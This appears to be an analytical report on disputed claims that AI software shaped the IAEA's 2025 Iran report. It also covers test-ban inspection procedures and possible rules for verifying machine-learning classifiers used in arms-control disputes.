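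The facts in these accounts come mainly from Bloomberg's article, which was published seven years before the disputed report. Crooke's article also mentions documents that Iran leaked on 12 June, which Iran claimed showed Grossi sharing MOSAIC's output with Israel, but it reproduces none of them. Several details that can be checked are wrong.

| Source | Claim | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
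| Ron Paul Institute | The agency had relied on "Palantir's Mosaic platform" since 2015 | The agency began building MOSAIC in 2015 and finished in May 2018; Palantir reportedly supplied one tool in it |
| Ron Paul Institute | The Board censured Iran on 6 June | The Board voted on 12 June |
| Ron Paul Institute | The software cast suspicion on over 60 Iranian sites | Bloomberg reported 60 unscheduled visits, not 60 sites |
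| Ron Paul Institute | The software flagged Lavisan-Shian, a site in Tehran, for the May report | The site first came up at a Board meeting in 2004 |
| Byline Times | The software flagged a surge of uranium between 6 and 12 June | The agency had issued its report on 31 May, and inspectors had measured the uranium |

These mistakes suggest that the people who made the main claim were embellishing Bloomberg's article and had no inside knowledge of the report, though they do not prove that the claim is false.

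Iran itself did not make the claim when it first answered the report. On 3 June its mission in Vienna sent an 18-page rebuttal, which the agency circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran objected to Israeli intelligence, photographs of doubtful origin and evidence it had not been shown, and blamed sabotage for the uranium traces. It did not mention software, although Palantir's role had been public since 2018.

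### What the agency based its report on

IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025) gives the full assessment of Iran's past and present issues that the Board had requested, based on "all safeguards-relevant information" available to the agency. That covers Iran's declarations, what inspectors had collected, satellite pictures, open sources, and information from third parties, which can include intelligence from other governments. The agency named no software, but it probably would not have done so even if it had used some. It is more useful to ask which findings rest on evidence that no algorithm could have produced.

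The clearest example is the uranium particles of man-made origin that inspectors found at three sites. They took the samples at a warehouse site in Turquzabad in 2019, and at Varamin and a place the agency calls Marivan in 2020. Iran suggested that scrap from a declared uranium plant might explain the Turquzabad particles, but the agency reported that they lacked an impurity common at that plant.

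One set of particles led back to a particular laboratory. Between 1995 and 2000, Iran's Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory made uranium metal from imported material with a distinctive level of the isotope uranium-236. The export papers recorded this level and the agency measured it, so it works as a fingerprint. In 2022 Iran dissolved the remaining metal and waste at another plant. The agency found that the solution had less uranium-236 than it should have, so uranium without the fingerprint must also have been in the tank. The laboratory's share follows from a simple formula:

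uranium from the laboratory = total uranium in the tank × (measured level / fingerprint level)

In an example with invented numbers, if the tank held 200 kilograms of uranium and the level was 90 percent of the fingerprint, 180 kilograms came from the laboratory and 20 from elsewhere. If Iran had declared that all 200 came from the laboratory, 20 kilograms of the laboratory's uranium would be missing from the accounts. The agency found such a shortfall, far larger than measurement error could explain. Iran replied that the tank had already contained leftover uranium. This explains the extra uranium, but not why the laboratory's waste contained less than Iran had declared in 2003. Iran filed corrected accounts in February 2024, withdrew them in October, and still denies that any uranium is missing.

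The agency then found the same fingerprint in particles from Turquzabad, which tied the warehouse site to the laboratory. Palantir's tool reportedly draws connections of this kind, but this one came from measurements that another laboratory could repeat.

The findings about weapons work rest on weaker public evidence. The agency relied partly on photographs and documents that Iran calls Israeli forgeries when it concluded that Iran had tested components for a nuclear device in 2003. Staff located the site, Marivan, by matching the shape of a mountain in the photographs to commercial satellite pictures, and inspectors later compared the photographs with the buildings there. These checks show where the photographs were taken, but much less about what was happening there. Iran's objection to evidence supplied by its enemy is strongest on this point, and it would be just as strong if the agency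 had used no software.

Software might still have influenced where the inspectors looked, but that would not explain the uranium found at Turquzabad. The agency's interest in that site began with a public allegation in September 2018. The agency could not confirm the allegation at first, and approached Iran only after satellite pictures showed someone scraping the ground.

The agency reported that it had no explanation for particles of low-enriched uranium at Turquzabad, some enriched to 18 percent, and had found no credible sign that Iran was still running a structured secret programme. The alarm about a possible bomb came mainly from Iran's stock of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which inspectors had verified directly. Grossi called the stock a serious concern in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*.

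Two outside analyses disagreed about policy, but both treated the report as a continuation of an old investigation. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern and Focus on Pragmatic Diplomacy* saw clear evidence of past violations but called the report "not revelatory" and warned against censuring Iran during negotiations. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, wanted the Board to refer Iran to the UN Security Council and criticized the agency for leaving out much of Iran's weapons work.

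### Grossi's replies

Grossi addressed the accusation at a press conference in New York on 29 October 2025. In the excerpts in UNifeed's *UN / IAEA GROSSI PRESSER* (2025), he told an Iranian journalist that he "vigorously" rejected the idea that a report had led to a war, and that the report had contained nothing fundamentally new. The excerpts omit his answer about Palantir, which appears in Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), a machine-written summary with a warning that it may contain mistakes. According to that summary, Grossi dismissed the idea that the agency blindly follows "some mysterious AI platform" and said that its inspectors draw the conclusions.

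Grossi's interview with a French broadcaster in November is better documented. France 24 (2025) quoted him as saying "our conclusions are made by human inspectors, not machines". Iran International's *IAEA chief says Iran still capable of building nuclear weapons* (2025) has "findings" instead of "conclusions". The difference is small, but in safeguards a conclusion is a formal judgement about a state, while a finding can be a single laboratory result. Grossi also said the agency uses AI to help process some data but never to judge compliance.

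These replies make clear who decides but not what software the agency runs. A denial that the agency relies on "Palantir's Mosaic" could be true simply because MOSAIC belongs to the agency, even if a Palantir tool was still part of it in 2025.

The agency had described the same division of labour before the dispute began. In January 2025 it invited 30 outside experts to a workshop in Vienna. The resulting IAEA report concluded that AI already helped to identify and prioritise relevant open-source information but could not recommend safeguards conclusions. It advised the agency to keep people in control, document its use of AI, and consider smaller, more transparent models for searching and classifying text. The workshop was meant to inform the agency's policies, so the report is good evidence of what the agency intended but not of what analysts did with the Iranian material.

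Sorting also gives software more influence than the phrase "human inspectors, not machines" suggests. The agency said in 2018 that it was collecting 140 million pieces of open-source information a year, or about 560,000 per working day. Its staff can read only a tiny fraction of that, so software largely determines what they see. If the software ranked material about one country higher than material about others, analysts would probably find more problems there, even if they made every judgement themselves.

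### What an outsider can check

The Board made the May report public on 12 June, so anyone can read the agency's reasoning. Outsiders can also buy satellite images for the dates in the report and check whether the buildings at Marivan disappeared when the agency said they did. They cannot examine the particles or the documents from third parties, or see which records an analyst opened first.

Even Iran, which had much better access, disputes what it was shown. The agency says it gave Iran detailed information, including photographs. Iran says it received no documents supporting the claims about Lavisan-Shian and had never heard that the particles at Turquzabad matched the laboratory's uranium. In a footnote, the agency acknowledged that it had told Iran about the match only recently and that Iran might need more time to reply.

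The agency has good reasons for this secrecy. Governments would stop passing on intelligence if the agency published it, and states would show inspectors less if their industrial and military secrets might come out. The secrecy also protects Iran, whose safeguards information the agency promised to keep confidential in a 2020 joint statement. The agency also accused Iran of collecting and analysing the agency's highly confidential documents. According to Albright and colleagues, these included questions that inspectors were planning to ask.

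To rule out an algorithm's influence, an outsider would need the software's output on Iran and a record of how analysts used it, and both would contain those same secrets. The program's code alone would reveal little. Outsiders can still ask whether someone without the software could have reached a given finding from the same evidence. The finding about the missing laboratory uranium passes this test because anyone with the measurements could repeat the calculation. Only people who have seen the documents can judge whether the finding about the 2003 weapons tests passes too.

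### How an unproven claim does damage

An accusation of this kind is easy to make because the agency does use software and much of its evidence is secret. The agency could not fully refute it without opening its files. The accusation also lets a state that has been asked where its uranium went change the subject to the inspectors' software.

The agency's choice of supplier made the claim easier to believe. Palantir began with CIA funding and, as PassBlue notes, announced a partnership with Israel's defence ministry in January 2024. Even if the tool only drew maps, Iran would have reason to worry about who could read its data. Governments had raised similar doubts long before the war. In 2018 Russia's envoy said that the agency's growing powers were justified only if safeguards stayed objective and depoliticised. The Non-Aligned Group, which includes Brazil and India, said that the agency's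 "integrity and credibility" were at stake.

The agency's credibility matters because inspectors can work only where a state lets them in. After the attacks, Iran passed a law limiting cooperation. In June 2026 Grossi told the Board that the agency could not do its job in Iran except at the Bushehr power plant, and that Iran had not engaged with it on the issues in the 2025 report (IAEA, 2026). The war explains Iran's lack of cooperation far better than the story about Palantir does. But the story fits with other verbal attacks on Grossi. Some Iranian officials called him an agent of Israeli intelligence, and the newspaper Kayhan demanded his execution.

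The claim also hides who was responsible for the decision. Governments on the Board voted to find Iran in non-compliance, and Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, warns that people can mistake such a finding for proof of a secret bomb programme. Anyone who believes an algorithm made the decision has no reason to ask those governments why they voted as they did.

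Grossi's firm denial could later be used against the agency. The agency already uses machine learning to help review its camera footage and plans to use more of it. If a future finding depended on something only a model had detected, an accused state could quote his words about "human inspectors, not machines."

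## Rules and procedures for contested findings

The IAEA Board of Governors could vote on Iran's compliance in June 2025 because Iran's safeguards agreement was in force. The procedure for suspected nuclear tests is equally detailed, but governments cannot use it until the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty enters into force.

### From a suspicious tremor to a vote

Under the test-ban treaty, the International Data Centre supplies evidence, and governments judge it. The treaty's protocol, printed in CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), entitles every member state to "open, equal, timely and convenient access" to all the network's data. If the centre's experts help a state identify an event, every other member may see the result. The protocol has no such rule for when the centre runs a state's own screening criteria or software. A government could therefore have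 the centre run its classifier on a thousand events and disclose only one result to the other members.

A government that suspects a nuclear test should first try to clear the matter up, although it may also demand an inspection at once. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) describes three formal routes. The government can directly question the suspected state, which must answer within 48 hours. It can ask the head of the treaty organization for any relevant information the staff hold. It can also go through the Executive Council, which must forward the question within 24 hours, allow 48 hours for a reply and pass the reply back within another 24 hours. The Council must also tell all other members about the exchange. A reply can meet these deadlines without being useful, and a government that is still dissatisfied can ask again and then call for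 a Council meeting.

An on-site inspection is the last step. Chalmers and Wingo cite a British argument that no remote method can establish beyond doubt that an underground event was a nuclear explosion. If that is right, even a perfect seismic classifier could not replace an inspection. A request for one must be based on the network's data, technical information from a state's own satellites and sensors, or both. During the negotiations, some governments wanted to exclude information from national sources, but the treaty allows it, so an accuser could probably cite the output of its own model.

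The treaty text in Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2019) sets a tight schedule.

| Deadline | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 6 hours after the request | The suspected state receives it |
| 24 hours | All member states receive it |
| About 3 days | The suspected state gives its explanation |
| 96 hours | The Executive Council votes |
| 6 days | The inspectors arrive |
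| 25 days after the vote | The inspectors send a progress report |
| 60 days after the vote | The inspection ends, unless the Council extends it by up to 70 days |

An inspection needs at least 30 votes in favor from the Council's 51 members, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against. The treaty divides the seats among six regions, and the three largest together hold only 29. An accuser therefore needs support from at least four regions. Once an inspection is under way, however, it continues after the progress report unless 26 members vote to stop it.

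Inspectors need to arrive quickly because xenon-133, a radioactive gas that fission produces, has a half-life of just over five days. Less than 1 percent of it remains six weeks after an explosion.

The inspectors may search one continuous area of at most 1,000 square kilometres, no more than 50 kilometres across, so the accuser has to know quite precisely where to look. The test-ban organization's positions for the two events in the June 2020 tremor in western China are 59 kilometres apart, too far for one inspection area to include both. According to Chalmers and Wingo, inspectors would very probably find evidence of an explosion above about 100 tons. NORSAR's estimate for the 2020 event was 3 to 15 tonnes, so an inspection that found nothing would not have cleared China.

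After an inspection, the suspected state has 48 hours to comment on the draft report. The Council then considers whether the state broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to ask. The treaty sets no special majority for these questions, so the general rule for matters of substance should apply, which requires two-thirds of all members, or 34 votes. If the Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, it can make the accuser pay for the preparations, or suspend the accuser's right to request inspections or sit on the Council. These penalties apply only to inspection requests, so they don't cover a government that makes its accusation in a speech, as the United States did in February 2026.

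### Why governments cannot use the procedure yet

The Council does not exist, because the conference of treaty members that must elect it can meet only once the treaty is in force, 180 days after the last of the 44 named states ratifies. Until then, nobody can vote on an inspection, and no state has a legal duty under the treaty to answer within 48 hours. *Verification Without a Treaty*, a report by Patton and Podvig for the UN's disarmament research institute, says disputes are especially hard to resolve when an accuser will not disclose the basis for its conclusion.

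Governments can still talk informally. Chalmers and Wingo recommend that nuclear-armed states start with voluntary test-site declarations and visits. They think it is easier to build confidence behind the scenes than to resolve concerns in public, and warn that governments could misuse the publicity that formal requests create. Similarly, Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) write in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that positions in compliance disputes can harden once the disputes become public. They draw this lesson from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty), which collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violations.

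Confidentiality makes more sense for accusations than for data. In 1997, outsiders used public recordings to correct the American claim about the Kara Sea, an error that had stood for weeks while the government discussed it privately. Governments could keep their first questions confidential and still make the recordings public.

### The inspection exercise in Namibia

The test-ban organization can rehearse inspections without the treaty in force, as it did in Namibia's Erongo region from 10 October to 20 November 2026. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that the organization shipped in about 150 tonnes of equipment and set up a base in the coastal town of Swakopmund. It had held similar exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026) reports that the search area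 covered about 900 square kilometres, just under the treaty's limit, and that the exercise cost 150 million Namibian dollars.

Robert Floyd, the organization's head, described the setup to the Russian newspaper Kommersant in November. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part, including Russians. An international team had written the scenario and planted physical evidence in the landscape. One group played the inspectors, and others played the inspected state or the governments that had asked for the inspection.

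The organizers planted the evidence, so they could count what the inspectors missed, which made the exercise a real test of searching. It tested other things less well. The organizers used no nuclear material, so the teams could not practise on fresh traces of an actual explosion. Some equipment came by sea, which would rarely be fast enough for a team that has to arrive within six days. The players of the inspected state had no real secret to protect, so the exercise reveals little about how a government with something to hide would treat inspectors.

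### The atomic agency's route to a verdict

In a safeguards dispute, international staff make the first judgement. The IAEA's statute requires inspectors to report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. In Iran's case, about five years passed between the last of the disputed samples and the Director General's report. Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, recounts that inspectors judged Iran's answers about the uranium not technically credible, and that the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions.

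Abstentions don't count in the Board's votes, so the resolution passed by a large majority. It would have failed under the test-ban rule for matters of substance, which would require 24 votes in favour on a board of 35 members. A divided council therefore gives more protection to a state accused of testing than a divided Board gives to a state accused of hiding uranium.

The Board did, however, have an expert assessment to vote on. The test-ban organization's staff would give the Council data, an inspection report and help, but no opinion on whether a state had complied. Council members without their own seismologists would have to rely on other governments' interpretations. Chalmers and Wingo point out that members may neither understand nor trust evidence from another state's intelligence, and the output of an opaque model would be at least as hard to accept.

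The two systems also differ in who can repeat the analysis. Every member of the test-ban treaty has a right to the network's recordings, whereas safeguards agreements forbid the agency to pass on what it learns about a state. The Board gets the agency's reports, but its members generally cannot rerun the measurements behind them, so if a learned model contributed to a finding, they would have to trust the staff's account of it.

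Politics still affects the verdict under either procedure. Patton and Podvig write that the same facts could lead to an accusation or a quiet settlement, depending on the politics at the time.

### An instrument that both sides accepted

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20, but the longer-range SS-25 remained legal. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the two missiles looked the same from outside, but the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. The plutonium in a warhead constantly gives off neutrons, some of which pass through the missile's casing, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart with a neutron detector without opening them.

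A calculation with invented numbers shows why such a device can satisfy both sides. Suppose that in a fixed time, at an agreed distance, the permitted missile produces 100 neutron counts on average and the banned one 300. Random counts scatter by about the square root of their average, here 10 and 17. A dividing line at 200 is more than five times the scatter away from either average, so chance alone would cause a wrong answer less than once in 10 million measurements. Physicists in Washington and Moscow could each do this calculation without trusting the other side.

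The detector also provided only the information the treaty required. A neutron count reveals much less about a warhead's design than a detailed measurement would, which matters to a host that wants to protect its secrets. Real missiles of both types existed, so experts could check the device against known examples, much as the two governments checked yield measurements in their 1988 joint experiment. The treaty helped too, by giving inspectors managed access to missile bases and creating a joint commission where the two sides could discuss problems.

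Some of the steps by which rivals can come to accept an instrument also work for a learned model.

| Step | Neutron detector | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Test it together on known examples | Experts can measure both types of missile | Works for earthquakes and chemical explosions, hardly at all for secret nuclear tests |
| Open it and examine it | An engineer can check what each part does | Anyone can read the numbers in the file, but not what they do together |
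| Confirm that nobody has changed it | Seals, and comparison with a reference copy | A short code computed from the file reveals any change |
| Work out how often it errs | Follows from the physics of counting | Has to be measured on examples |
| Let the other side study it | Low risk | The other side can search it privately for errors |

The third step works better for software than for hardware. Two governments can compare the codes for their copies of a model in seconds, while tamper protection for a camera needs seals, housings and regular visits. But matching codes only prove that both sides have the same model, not that the model is good.

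The comparison fails when it comes to inspecting the device. Fujimoto and Benz write that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can validate against objective standards, and that AI has nothing comparable. They are discussing how to verify military AI rather than how to use AI in verification, but the difficulty is the same. They judge methods for explaining neural networks too immature to produce evidence that all experts would accept. A seismologist could still inspect NET-VISA in much the way an engineer inspects a detector, because the model's parts are detection probabilities and travel times.

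Letting the other side study a verification tool is also much riskier when the tool is a model. To deceive the neutron detector, a host would have to change what physically comes out of the missile while inspectors stood beside it. A government with a copy of a model can privately test ways to deceive it as often as it likes.

Rivals may also accept a model more readily if they first use it where little is at stake, which is impossible if they first hear about it in an accusation. Baker observes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, and that the two superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. Analysts similarly used NET-VISA as a second source for years before the states' experts approved it as the first.

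### Rules for learned models

The test-ban treaty has no rules written for learned models, though some of what such rules would need already exists in the treaty or in working practice.

Rival governments could agree on a shared set of test data and run any model on the same events. The network's archive could supply recordings of thousands of earthquakes and mine blasts, though the parties would have to agree on what each event was. But developers can tune a model to a test they know. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a classifier, each with a true detection rate of 90 percent, and tries them all on the same 100 recorded explosions. By chance alone, the best version would score about 95 or 96 percent. A cheat could also learn from known test data which kinds of explosion the model had been tuned on. The organization's staff could keep some of the data secret and allow each model one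 attempt, but governments would then have to accept labels they could not check.

Independent opponents, like the team that planted evidence in Namibia, could try to make the model fail. They would belong neither to the developer nor to an accusing or accused state. Of these measures, only this one directly addresses deliberate deception, since ordinary test data contain none. It has two serious weaknesses. A list of the model's failures would help anyone who wanted to exploit them. And the opponents may find no failures only because they had a few months and a small budget, while a state planning a secret test would have years. The opponents could report how often they succeeded and describe their methods only to the developer. That would reduce the first problem, but other governments could not judge whether the attempts were any good.

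Governments could also agree on maximum error rates before any particular country is under suspicion. For example, they could agree that nobody may cite a model in an inspection request unless it wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 innocent events. The treaty already has a place for such a rule in the operational manual, where the data centre's screening criteria belong. The Executive Council has to approve changes to the manual. The false alarm rate is easy to check. If a model flagged none of 3,000 innocent events, its true rate would be below one in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence, and the network records far more than 3,000 events a year.

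The rate of missed tests is the main obstacle to agreeing on a model's error rates. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model catches at least 90 percent of nuclear tests, it would have to catch 29 out of 29. Catching all ten tests since 1996 would support a rate of only about 74 percent, and only for tests like those ten, which nobody had tried to hide from the model. An agreed figure for missed tests would therefore seem more reliable than it was. Publishing the model's cutoff would also show a cheating state how inconspicuous an explosion has to be to escape detection. An agreement that covered only false alarms would be more honest, and it would protect innocent states, which have the most to lose from a false accusation.

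The easiest measure is for the operator to log which version of the model ran, on which data, with which settings and with what result, so that others can repeat the run. The agency's 2025 expert workshop similarly advised the agency to document its use of AI. The main objection is that a log covers only the runs that someone chose to log. A government could try ten models on a suspicious tremor and record only the one that classified it as an explosion.

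A government could largely answer the suspicion that it picked a model to suit a disputed event by depositing a cryptographic hash of the model with the test-ban organization before any dispute arose. The hash does not reveal how the model works, so a cheat would learn nothing from it. Patton and Podvig propose related tools for missile silos. A state would make a cryptographically protected declaration about its silos, and publicly available random numbers would determine which ones it had to show to satellites, so it could not choose the convenient ones. Random numbers could also select the events used to test a deposited model. Still, a government with ten models could deposit all ten and choose among them later, so the organization would have to limit how many each state could register.

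The right to raw data and re-analysis is the only one of these measures that the treaty already contains in full, at least for the network's own data. The strongest objection is that a state planning a test could use the same right to study how well the network records small events on its territory. This objection has some merit, but such a state could learn much of this from its own seismometers, while a falsely accused state without good seismologists has few other ways to defend itself. The right also does not cover recordings from a government's own secret sensors, which is a large gap because an accusation may be based on them.

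Members' right to obtain the data centre's techniques makes it hard to protect a model by keeping it secret. If the centre adopted a learned classifier, a state that might later be accused on the basis of its output could ask for a copy. The classifier would therefore have to work even after opponents had studied it, which is a much higher standard than accuracy on past events. A government could avoid this rule by running its own model nationally, but it would then have to persuade 30 members of the Council to vote for an inspection based on a score they could not reproduce.
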